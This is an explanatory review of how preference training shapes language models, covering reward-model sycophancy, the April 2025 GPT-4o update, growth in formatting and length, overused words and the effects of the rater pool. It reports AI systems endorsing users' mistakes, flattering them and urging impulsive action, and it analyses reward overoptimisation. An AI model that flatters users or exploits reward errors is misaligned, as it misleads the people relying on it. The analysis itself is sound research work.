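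To test whether existing reward models favor agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged a correct answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

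That is a high failure rate for factual questions, but correction still scored higher on most prompts. Random scoring would favour agreement on about half. The figure shows that reward models often fail to penalise agreement with a mistake, not that they generally favour it. The experiment did not measure how human raters would have chosen between the same replies, so it does not show where the failures come from.

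Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a full correction 45% of the time. When the correction was a short sentence such as "I don't think that's right", the agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time across all difficulty levels. Much of that 95% probably reflects a preference for detail, because the short correction contained no explanation.

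### What optimisation does with the scores

Best-of-n selection moved sycophancy in whichever direction these average scores indicated. Shapira and colleagues also compared a model from before preference training with a version trained by PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts.

The overall rate of agreement can rise even if the reward model favours correction on most prompts, because training can change a trait only where the starting model's replies vary. Suppose the reward model favours agreement on 35% of prompts, and training raises the model's rate of agreement on these from 50% to 80%. On the other 65%, the model initially agrees with the user 5% of the time, and training reduces this to zero. The overall rate still rises by about seven percentage points.

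Sharma and colleagues' optimisation results were mixed. They sampled up to 32 replies from an early version of Claude and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. This made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer and reduced mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake without correcting it, for example by discussing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, mimicry rose, as did biased feedback like that in the sunlight example. In an older training run with a different reward model, biased feedback rose and the model adopted users' wrong answers more often, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

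Mimicry fell under selection but rose under training, although both used the same reward model. One possible reason is that selection scores replies to the test prompts themselves, whereas training uses other prompts and the model applies what it learned from them to the test prompts. If agreeing with users raises the score in many training conversations, a model may learn to agree even where the reward model would have scored a correction higher. Sharma and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments also started from different models.

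Of the three behaviors, only biased feedback rose in both training runs. That fits the regression, in which agreement and truthfulness both made raters more likely to prefer a reply. A preference for truthfulness can limit agreement more on a quiz question than when a user asks for an opinion of their own writing.

The choice of baseline also matters for the best-of-n results. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of Claude 2's reward model by adding a short request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Selecting replies with the original model reduced two kinds of sycophancy below the starting rate, but selecting with the modified version consistently produced less sycophantic replies.

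The difference can be large when the starting model is strongly inclined to agree. In another test, Sharma and colleagues told the starting model to argue for the user's misconception and sampled 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply that Claude 2's reward model picked still endorsed the mistake about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which takes a truthful reply whenever there is one, would have reduced that rate to about 25%.

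In an influential earlier study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested models on multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a political, philosophical or research view. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the study found large models already tended to agree with the user before preference training, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

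### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of an update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The new version of GPT-4o reached all users on April 25, 2025. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

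In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes users' ratings probably made the shift larger, because they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

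An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal could have such a sudden effect. Suppose a flattering reply's score is 0.1 lower than a plain one's on the main signal and 0.2 higher in the users' ratings. Flattery then lowers the total score by 0.025 if the ratings make up 25% of the total, but raises it by 0.02 if they make up 40%. At β = 0.01, a model that starts out flattering in 20% of its replies would end at 2% in the first case and 65% in the second.

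This is the agreeable model from Lambert's account, which users liked in trials but which felt off to expert testers. Some testers also worried about its tone and style, but internal testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, and later said this was the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its review process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials go well.

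The episode is suggestive evidence of amplification, but it is hard to interpret because several changes happened together and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a training run that left out only the users' ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. The episode does show the limits of a preference share measured right after someone reads a reply. A person can enjoy having a bad idea praised and regret it a month later, and the thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

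### Agreement that predates preference training

Yao and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim in front, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim moved the model's log-odds towards the named answer. They also measured the model's lead, which is how far its own answer was ahead of the named one before the claim.

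Every raw text predictor already moved towards the claim, and it moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Some of this movement is just an effect of repetition, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement.

Later training made the models much more confident in their answers, with typical log-odds leads two to twenty times as large. A larger lead can hide the user's influence. If a model's answer leads by 2 and a user's claim reduces that lead by 2.5, the answer changes. If training raises the lead to 6, the same claim leaves the answer unchanged. Counting changed answers would then suggest that the model had become less sycophantic, even though the claim had just as much influence.

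The results were different in conversations, where Yao and colleagues replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The raw models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named an alternative answer, most finished models gave up firm answers almost as readily as weak ones.

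The tendency to give in to a challenge therefore seems to come from training that follows the raw text predictor, but not necessarily from preference training. Tülu 3 was most likely to give in after the imitation stage, before it had learned from any comparisons, and DPO then made it less likely. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at the imitation stage, at DPO and at the last stage. The findings about raw models are less settled than those about finished ones. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which smaller raw models dropped their answers about half the time when challenged. In Yao and colleagues' own study, both the raw and the finished models only had to produce a letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

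Even when sycophancy rises during preference training, raters' preferences may not be the cause. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy emerges at the DPO stage in OLMo 3. It was at least as high when they replaced DPO with any of six related methods that also learn from preferred and rejected replies. Removing up to 60,000 training examples that seemed most responsible hardly affected sycophancy, although the same kind of filtering had worked well against other unwanted behaviours. Blank and colleagues argue that the model picks up sycophancy from the teacher model that wrote the replies, even through data that look neutral. If they are right, a model can become sycophantic at this stage even if no rater favours agreement.

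Tests of current commercial models cannot separate these origins. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers eleven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and compares each conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the user's words, but the companies offer only the finished models, so outsiders can't compare them with versions from before preference training.

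### Why would raters reward agreement?

Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons a rater might choose the agreeing reply. The rater might sympathise with the user and choose it because it seems kinder or spares them embarrassment, or might share the user's mistaken belief and think the reply is correct. A sympathetic rater should favour agreement whichever side the user takes, while a mistaken rater should favour the same false answer even if the user has expressed no opinion.

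The regression on HH-RLHF fits sympathy somewhat better, since raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even with GPT-4's judgment of its truthfulness held constant. But the crowd-workers who produced that dataset wrote the messages themselves and then chose between the replies, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. The raters in the misconception test had not written the messages, and their accuracy fell as the misconceptions became harder, which fits shared mistakes or successful persuasion better than sympathy.

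Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. This could happen even if nobody wants to be flattered. Suppose 30% of raters believe a certain myth, and each rater picks the reply that fits their own belief 90% of the time. If a random rater judges replies to a message that asserts the myth, the agreeing reply wins 34% of the time, because most raters don't believe the myth. If the person who wrote the message judges them, the agreeing reply wins 90% of the time, because only believers write such messages. The same group of raters would therefore train a reward model to correct the myth in the first case and to endorse it in the second.

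No one has yet tested the conjecture directly. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update came from the people who had written the messages, so that episode fits the conjecture, but too many other things changed for it to serve as a test. A proper experiment would have both the message writers and a group of strangers rate the same pairs of replies, then train one model on each set of ratings. Recording every rater's own view beforehand would help to separate sympathy from shared mistakes. If the strangers' ratings produced an equally sycophantic model, it would matter less than Shapira and colleagues suspect whether the rater is also the user, and developers could not expect to reduce sycophancy much just by having strangers rate the replies.

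## Why do length, formatting and favourite words grow under preference training?

Style is much easier to measure than flattery or opinion, because a short program can count the bold words in a million replies. Researchers can measure a style trait at each step, from the raters' choices to the reward model's scores to the trained model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this for bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*.

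### From preference data to the trained model

One public preference dataset holds about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the replies that users preferred and 31.7% of those they rejected. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred replies and 4.5% of rejected ones.

If the two replies in each pair were formatted independently, these figures would mean that when only one reply had the feature, users chose it 58% of the time for lists and 63% of the time for bold text. The true shares are probably higher, because a prompt that calls for a list tends to get one from both models, so the same difference must come from fewer pairs in which only one reply has a list. Neither figure isolates the effect of formatting, because users may have been voting for better models that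 also use more of it.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by taking replies that had a given format and removing only that format, which gave them 200 matched pairs for each format. GPT-4 Turbo and several public reward models then chose between the two versions in each pair. One of the reward models, FsfairX, was trained on RLHFlow, a mixture of 700,000 comparisons from other public datasets. The second and third columns below show how often a format appeared in preferred and rejected replies, and the last two show how often each model picked the formatted version of a matched pair.

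| Format | Arena users | RLHFlow data | FsfairX | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 2.2% / 1.9% | 64.5% | 87.3% |
| Openings such as "Sure" | 7.3% / 6.5% | 5.6% / 5.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 15.4% / 15.9% | 28.5% | 80.5% |
| Emoji | 0.7% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 15.0% | 86.8% |

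FsfairX leans the same way as its training data on all six formats, but it picks the favoured version much more often. This may not mean that it exaggerated the preference. By the same rough estimate as before, bold text won about 58% of the mixed pairs in RLHFlow. A reward model that had learned this figure exactly would score the bold version 0.33 higher in every matched pair, and would therefore pick it 100% of the time. We would need the size of the score gap to know whether FsfairX exaggerated, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report only which version won.

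Next, they deliberately created a bias. They removed every example with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, the AI-rated dataset from the section on opinions, then added a few matched pairs in which the formatted reply always won. Without the added pairs, the reward model picked lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the pairs made up 0.14% of the training data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, a 0.7% share raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

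A tiny minority of the data could have this effect because the rest contained no lists, so every pair in which only one reply had a list favoured the list. The experiment shows how few examples can set the score of a trait that the other data never vary. A dataset with thousands of mixed pairs should be much harder to skew.

Finally, the researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B that had already had imitation training but no preference training. The reward model for this test had been trained on both kinds of added pair, 0.7% for bold text and 1.4% for lists.

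| Model | Replies with bold text | Replies with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

In iterative DPO, the model writes new replies in each round, the reward model ranks them, and the model trains on those rankings before the next round. All the methods in the table used the same number of prompts, so the rounds made the difference. One reason is that each round takes the previous model as its reference, which lets the model move further from where it started. In theory, three completed rounds at β = 0.1 with the same scores have the same optimum as a single round at β = 0.033. Another reason is that a reward model can only reward bold text when some reply contains it. If 0.4% of replies contain bold text at the start, about 2% of prompts would produce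 at least one bold reply in five attempts, compared with about 19% if the starting rate is 4.2%.

Best-of-n had a much weaker effect. With Llama-3-8B-it, a finished chat model that already formats heavily, choosing from 256 replies raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the reward model had ranked every bold reply above every plain one, and every reply had the same 42.8% chance of containing bold text whatever the prompt, choosing from just eight replies would have raised the share with bold text to about 99%. So either other qualities usually outweigh formatting when replies differ in formatting, or the prompt largely determines the formatting and the 256 replies look alike.

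### Raters' taste or the reward model's mistake?

Preference training can spread bold text in two ways. Raters may like it a little, and optimisation then exaggerates that preference. Alternatively, the reward model may have learned to score bold text highly only because it coincided with good replies in the data, even though no rater cares about it.

The trained model looks the same whether raters prefer a trait or the reward model favours it by mistake. Suppose raters choose bold replies 55% of the time, which gives those replies a score advantage of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the optimal model uses bold text in 65% of replies, up from 20% before training. If raters are indifferent and the reward model adds 0.2 by mistake, the result is also 65%. Collecting more comparisons would remove the mistake, but if the preference is real, it would only measure that preference more precisely.

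Mistakes matter more as optimisation gets stronger, because the highest-scoring replies are disproportionately ones the reward model overrates. If quality and error varied equally and independently, each following a bell curve, half of the winning reply's lead would be error. Quality would still rise, but half as fast as the score. It falls when the largest errors are bigger than the largest differences in quality, or when whatever earns the undeserved credit makes replies worse. This decline in quality as the score keeps rising is called *reward overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

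Only a judge without the same bias can detect such a fall. In the iterative DPO run, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat replies, climbed from 10.2% to 20.7%, 28.3% and 33.1% over the three rounds. These scores show no sign of overoptimisation, but AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4, which itself picks bold text in nine out of ten matched pairs. The benchmark's correction for length would not remove the advantage of bold text. Scores changed far less on tests that need no judge of style. Between the start and the third round, scores on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5% and from 30.0% to 30.7%, and the score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%.

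Counting how often a reward model disagrees with its raters doesn't separate taste from mistakes either. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF and found that it scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of that dataset's pairs. Some of these cases may be careless ratings. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. The two models could share a bias, though, so this doesn't prove the raters wrong.

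A better test is to have new raters judge matched pairs that differ only in the trait, then compare their choices with the probability implied by the reward model's score gap. For example, a gap of 0.2 in favour of bold text implies that raters will choose it 55% of the time. If they do, the reward model has learned their preference. If they choose it 50% of the time, the higher score is an error, and a figure in between means some of each. The raters have to be new because a reward model can also learn chance patterns in the original choices. The test also needs many raters, because a margin of error of two percentage points requires about 2,400 independent judgements. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues built suitable pairs for six formats but had only models judge them, so their study can't show how much of the preference for bold text comes from humans.

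### Length and confidence

Preferred replies also tend to be longer. In the Arena data, they averaged 192 words, against 160 for rejected ones. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 chose, the averages were 325 and 239. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brought over imitation. Researchers have since treated length as a serious confounder, and AlpacaEval now uses a regression to estimate what each model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as its opponent's.

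Lambert attributes the growth in length mainly to taste. Longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, and training fits the average rater, even though some readers would prefer a short reply. But raters don't always reward extra length. He notes that while Starling Beta, an open model trained with PPO, rose ten places on Chatbot Arena as its replies grew longer, the Llama 3 chat models did extremely well there with more succinct replies than their rivals.

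A matched pair is harder to build for length than for bold text, because extra words nearly always add content. If raters prefer a 190-word reply to a 160-word one, they may like an extra example rather than the length itself. A cleaner test would lengthen a reply only by repeating what it already says. If a reward model scored the padded version higher but fresh raters preferred the original, the model would have learned a shortcut.

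There is less evidence on expressed confidence. In Sharma and colleagues' regression on HH-RLHF, an authoritative tone was one of the better predictors of which reply raters preferred. The openings in the table, such as "Sure", are a poor measure of confidence because they express willingness to help rather than certainty about a fact. A proper test would compare plain statements with the same statements preceded by "I think", using equal numbers of true and false statements. Raters who preferred the plain version only when it was true would be rewarding accuracy, while those who preferred it whether or not it was true would be teaching the model to sound sure.

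### "Delve", "nuanced" and other favourites

"Delve" is the best-known word that language models overuse, but there are many others. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares human and machine-written English, and "emphasize" appears 16 times in the human text and 5,180 times in the machine-written text.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured such changes in Llama 3.2-3B, a small model that Meta released both as a raw text predictor and as a finished assistant. Both versions continued about 9,850 medical abstracts from 2020. The assistant used "underscore" 125 times per million words and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 4 and 0.6 for the raw model. The raw model wrote "nuanced" only about once in the sample, so the size of that rise is very uncertain. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the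 raw model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the people who wrote the abstracts.

Juzek and Ward then ran the kind of test described above. They had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, then paired abstracts of the same length, one with many of these words and one with few. Nine in ten of the raters came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, all from countries where English is widely used. Juzek and Ward chose them because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. In about 4,000 usable judgements of 30 pairs, raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

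Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every judgement as independent, although the same people rated many pairs and the same pairs recurred. They also fitted a model that accounts for this repetition, but its test compares the 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The test implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

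If the preference is real, it may still be too weak to explain the overuse. When raters choose one version 52.4% of the time, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that version by 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would take a β of about 0.03 even if that word accounted for the whole preference. That β is within the usual range, but raters preferred abstracts with several of the words, so each word must account for only part of the preference, and the β needed would be lower still.

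"Nuanced" fits the explanation worst. It had the largest increase of any word, yet raters chose the version with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time when that version contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Perhaps people have learned to associate the word with chatbots. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), raters in India showed no significant preference overall, and they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. The raters whose choices shaped the first version of ChatGPT had no such associations. Experiments with new raters can therefore underestimate the original raters' preference for a word, because training has since made that word common. The 2024 experiment also had ChatGPT work chosen words into abstracts where they did not always fit, a problem the later experiment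 avoided.

Comparing a raw model with a finished assistant also can't show which stage of training is responsible. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most likely source and say that imitation is not known to cause overuse, but evidence from open models now points to imitation in some cases. Parikh traced the overuse of "serendipity" to the imitation stage, where only 395 of 2.15 million examples contain the word. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar case from Hamilton and Mimno. They traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

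The evidence on favourite constructions is just as mixed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that RLHF is probably the decisive cause of models' fondness for "not X but Y", but bases this on research on single words. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin version of the construction in models at different stages of training. The commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 times for human writers. The twelve open checkpoints were taken before or after imitation training and, in two model families, after DPO. Ten of them used it fewer than 0.5 times. So imitation and DPO on public data don't automatically produce the habit, though commercial developers' private data still could.

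Raters' taste is better supported as an explanation for the growth of "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that raters in public preference datasets favour replies containing the phrase, and that people do so more consistently than AI judges. All four reward models tested also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. However, the effects are small, and the comparison of raters' choices controls only for length. Deleting the clause also removes some meaning, so the higher scores may reflect the content of the clause instead of its wording.

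### A taste for the familiar

Raters may also have a more general preference for text that sounds familiar, which would affect every word and format at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before, and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues model the effect by splitting the reward model's score in two:

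score = real quality + α × ln(reference probability of the reply)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for penalised training gives each reply a probability proportional to

(reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(real quality/β)

If several replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. As shown earlier, training leaves the ratio between two replies unchanged when their scores are equal. Typicality bias gives the more familiar of two equally good replies a higher score, so its share grows. Suppose a model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time and another, just as funny, 40% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the first joke's share rises to 94%.

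One estimate, 0.57, comes from 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. The more typical reply in each pair, meaning the one to which a raw language model assigned a higher probability, received the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance would predict. A reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time. In four other datasets, the more typical reply won between 51.6% and 61.7% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the language model. Those comparisons did not hold correctness constant, and AI judges supplied some of the ratings.

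There is reasonable evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but the estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula, because it comes from the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, the same preference corresponds to an α of only 0.0057. The exponent at β = 0.1 is then 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the first joke's share rises from 60% to 61%. Even at β = 0.01, it would reach only 65%. For a one-word answer, the two measures nearly coincide and typicality could matter a great deal, but an estimate from long replies may not hold for single words.

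In Parikh's checkpoints, most of the narrowing in one-word answers came before the preference stage, which is another reason for caution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that some models are more varied than the texts they should match. A widespread taste for the familiar may well contribute to narrow output, but these estimates don't show that it is the main cause.

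### When readers want the new style

Some of the growth in formatting is an improvement. Lambert objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer", since style affects how well a reader can use the information. He compares two versions of Tülu 3 explaining what RLHF is. Before preference training, the model wrote four paragraphs of prose. Afterwards it gave much the same information with 13 list items and 15 phrases in bold. A reader looking for the applications of RLHF will find them faster in the second version. The answer also grew longer, although the developers had used a form of DPO that controls for length.

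A starting rate of 0.4% for bold text is no more natural than 27%. Chat users may want headings and lists far more often than the imitation data supplied them, in which case a model that used more of them would be correcting a shortage. Lambert also describes developers who went too far, and whose models excelled on automatic chat benchmarks but had few users. In 2023, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO improved human ratings of its models but lowered their benchmark scores.

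Matched pairs can show that people like a format, but not how much of it they want. A rater who sees "nuanced" once in an abstract may think it well chosen, but an editor who finds it in forty abstracts in a week will not, even though each abstract may have won its own comparison. To measure the effect of this repetition, researchers would have to show raters a batch of replies from each model and ask which batch they would rather keep reading.

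## Does changing who rates change the model?

In small experiments, changing the raters has changed the model, usually by only a few percentage points. The model doesn't always shift in the direction the raters' own scores would suggest, and a group's share of the rater pool doesn't reliably predict its influence.

### Who the raters have been

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on data from about 40 contractors, whom it hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI chose the contractors using a screening test that favoured people whose rankings of replies matched its researchers' own. Contractors selected this way may resemble those researchers more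 than they resemble other people in their own countries.

A pool this small can also fail to reflect the majority view by chance. Suppose 55% of a population prefers the warm reply to the panicking presenter, and each person's preference is fixed. If a developer picks 40 people at random, most of them will prefer the blunt reply about one time in five.

PRISM, the collection of conversations that Karouzos and colleagues drew on for their prompts about values, has a much broader pool of raters. Hannah Kirk and colleagues released it in 2024 with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. With 1,500 randomly chosen raters, the same accident would happen less than once in ten thousand draws. But a larger pool reduces only the errors that come from chance, and people who sign up for online studies can share a lean that the wider public lacks.

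Commercial developers have since disclosed less about their raters than OpenAI did in 2022. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI doesn't say which ChatGPT users supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most of what outsiders know about how the choice of raters affects a model therefore comes from experiments on small open models.

### The same replies, rated by different groups

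*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of the rater pool. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. These participants rated replies from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety filtering, to gender-related prompts, many of them hostile. For some replies, the researchers had told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

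Each participant rated five replies for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Participants gave 27,375 ratings in total, 5,475 for each quality. All groups rated replies from the same set of 1,761, so a difference between groups can't be due to one of them seeing different topics.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated the training on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini gave each reply a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and labeled it as emotionally aware or not.

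Averaged over the seven models, emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'. The judge marked each reply yes or no for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means that about five more replies in a hundred showed it. Toxicity was 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's.

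DPO on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, about seven times the effect of switching from men's ratings to women's. The rule for combining ratings also affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. For emotional awareness, DPO on everyone's ratings raised the score by only 0.083, and the choice of rater group had more than half as large an effect.

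The effects also seemed limited to the quality the raters judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

The gaps appear across seven models, so they are not a quirk of one architecture. But all seven models were trained on the same two sets of ratings, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison involving them uses at most 690 ratings from each group. Models trained on two random halves of a single group would also differ slightly, and the reported p-values, which run from 0.001 to 0.010, don't account for that. The groups may also differ in age or country, even though they supplied equal numbers of ratings.

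### Did the models exaggerate the raters' differences?

Ali and colleagues plot each gap between models next to the gap between the groups that trained them. Comparing their sizes takes care because the raters' gaps come from a regression on the log-odds scale. For example, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating a reply higher for emotional awareness. If 50% of liberals agreed that a reply was emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would. A given gap in log-odds corresponds to the largest gap in percentage points near 50%, so the table gives the largest gap between raters that each regression result allows.

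| Comparison | Quality | Largest gap between raters | Gap between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | −0.06 | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | −0.09 | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | +0.05 | −0.035 |

The differences are similar in size but have opposite signs in every row. Models trained on ratings from the groups that scored the existing replies more generously scored worse.

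One column records how people scored finished replies, and the other records how GPT-4o-mini judged what the models later wrote. Because these are different measures, a larger or smaller gap between the models would not show amplification. Testing for amplification would require each group's preference share, which here means how often its members favoured the more emotionally aware of two replies.

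Generous scoring alone doesn't necessarily affect the model, because DPO uses only which of two replies scored higher. If White raters give the warm reply a 4 and the blunt one a 3, while Black raters give them a 5 and a 4, both groups produce the same training pair. Generosity could still matter at the top of the scale, because a group that gives both replies a 5 produces no preference to train on. Otherwise, the gap between the models must come from how the groups ordered the replies, how consistently they did so, or chance.

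The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also have created part of the gap. It agreed with human experts about 85% of the time in a check on 50 replies, but it applies one standard of emotional awareness to every model. If Black raters look for something different in a reply to an upset user, a model that had learned their preferences perfectly could still score lower. Members of both groups could rate both models' new replies to test this.

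### Other experiments that vary the raters

*Whose Preferences?* (2024) studied content moderation by asking people to compare how a platform should treat two sentences. Age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity all influenced the answers, even when people were asked what the average American would think. Models trained on different groups' answers differed in accuracy on a shared test set. These models only predicted judgements, as a reward model does, so the result shows that differences between raters can carry over to such a model, but not that they affect a chatbot's replies.

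A small exploratory experiment found that changing the raters had much less effect when the conversations were neutral. The researchers took PRISM comparisons by raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, leaving out conversations about politics or values. They used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 600 pairs per country. They then gave each copy 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys. No copy was reliably better at matching its own country's answers, and all four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion.

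The copies differed slightly in style. The American-trained copy used more colons, and the British-trained copy used more question marks. But a classifier using 22 such features could tell the two apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the 22 features differed by more than their margins of error, while chance alone would produce about one.

The lack of any shift in opinion is unsurprising, since comparisons of small talk give raters little reason to favour one view of religion over another. The experiment also used few pairs and a small model, so it could have missed a modest effect. It doesn't show what would happen if raters in the four countries judged replies about religion itself.

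*BA-DPO* (2026) covers the opposite case, where the preference data lean one way. Before preference training, its model signed with names from each group equally often, so any later lean had to come from the preference stage. Models trained with DPO learned the bias in the data in every setting tested, and this held for every model, including those with half a billion and eight billion parameters. This is good evidence that a model with no initial lean can learn one from raters, but it doesn't show how large a lean to expect from a particular group of people.

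### Why headcount can mislead

A rater's group only weakly predicts how that person will judge a particular reply. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Across all participants, raters scored the same reply differently in about 85% of cases.

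*Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested how well language models predict individual people's judgements of texts and found no relevant association with their backgrounds, though it cites other research that did. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), a Llama model given descriptions of the raters along with the text predicted ratings better than models given only the text, but the demographic details did not help. Balancing a pool of raters by age or party may therefore leave most differences in taste unbalanced.

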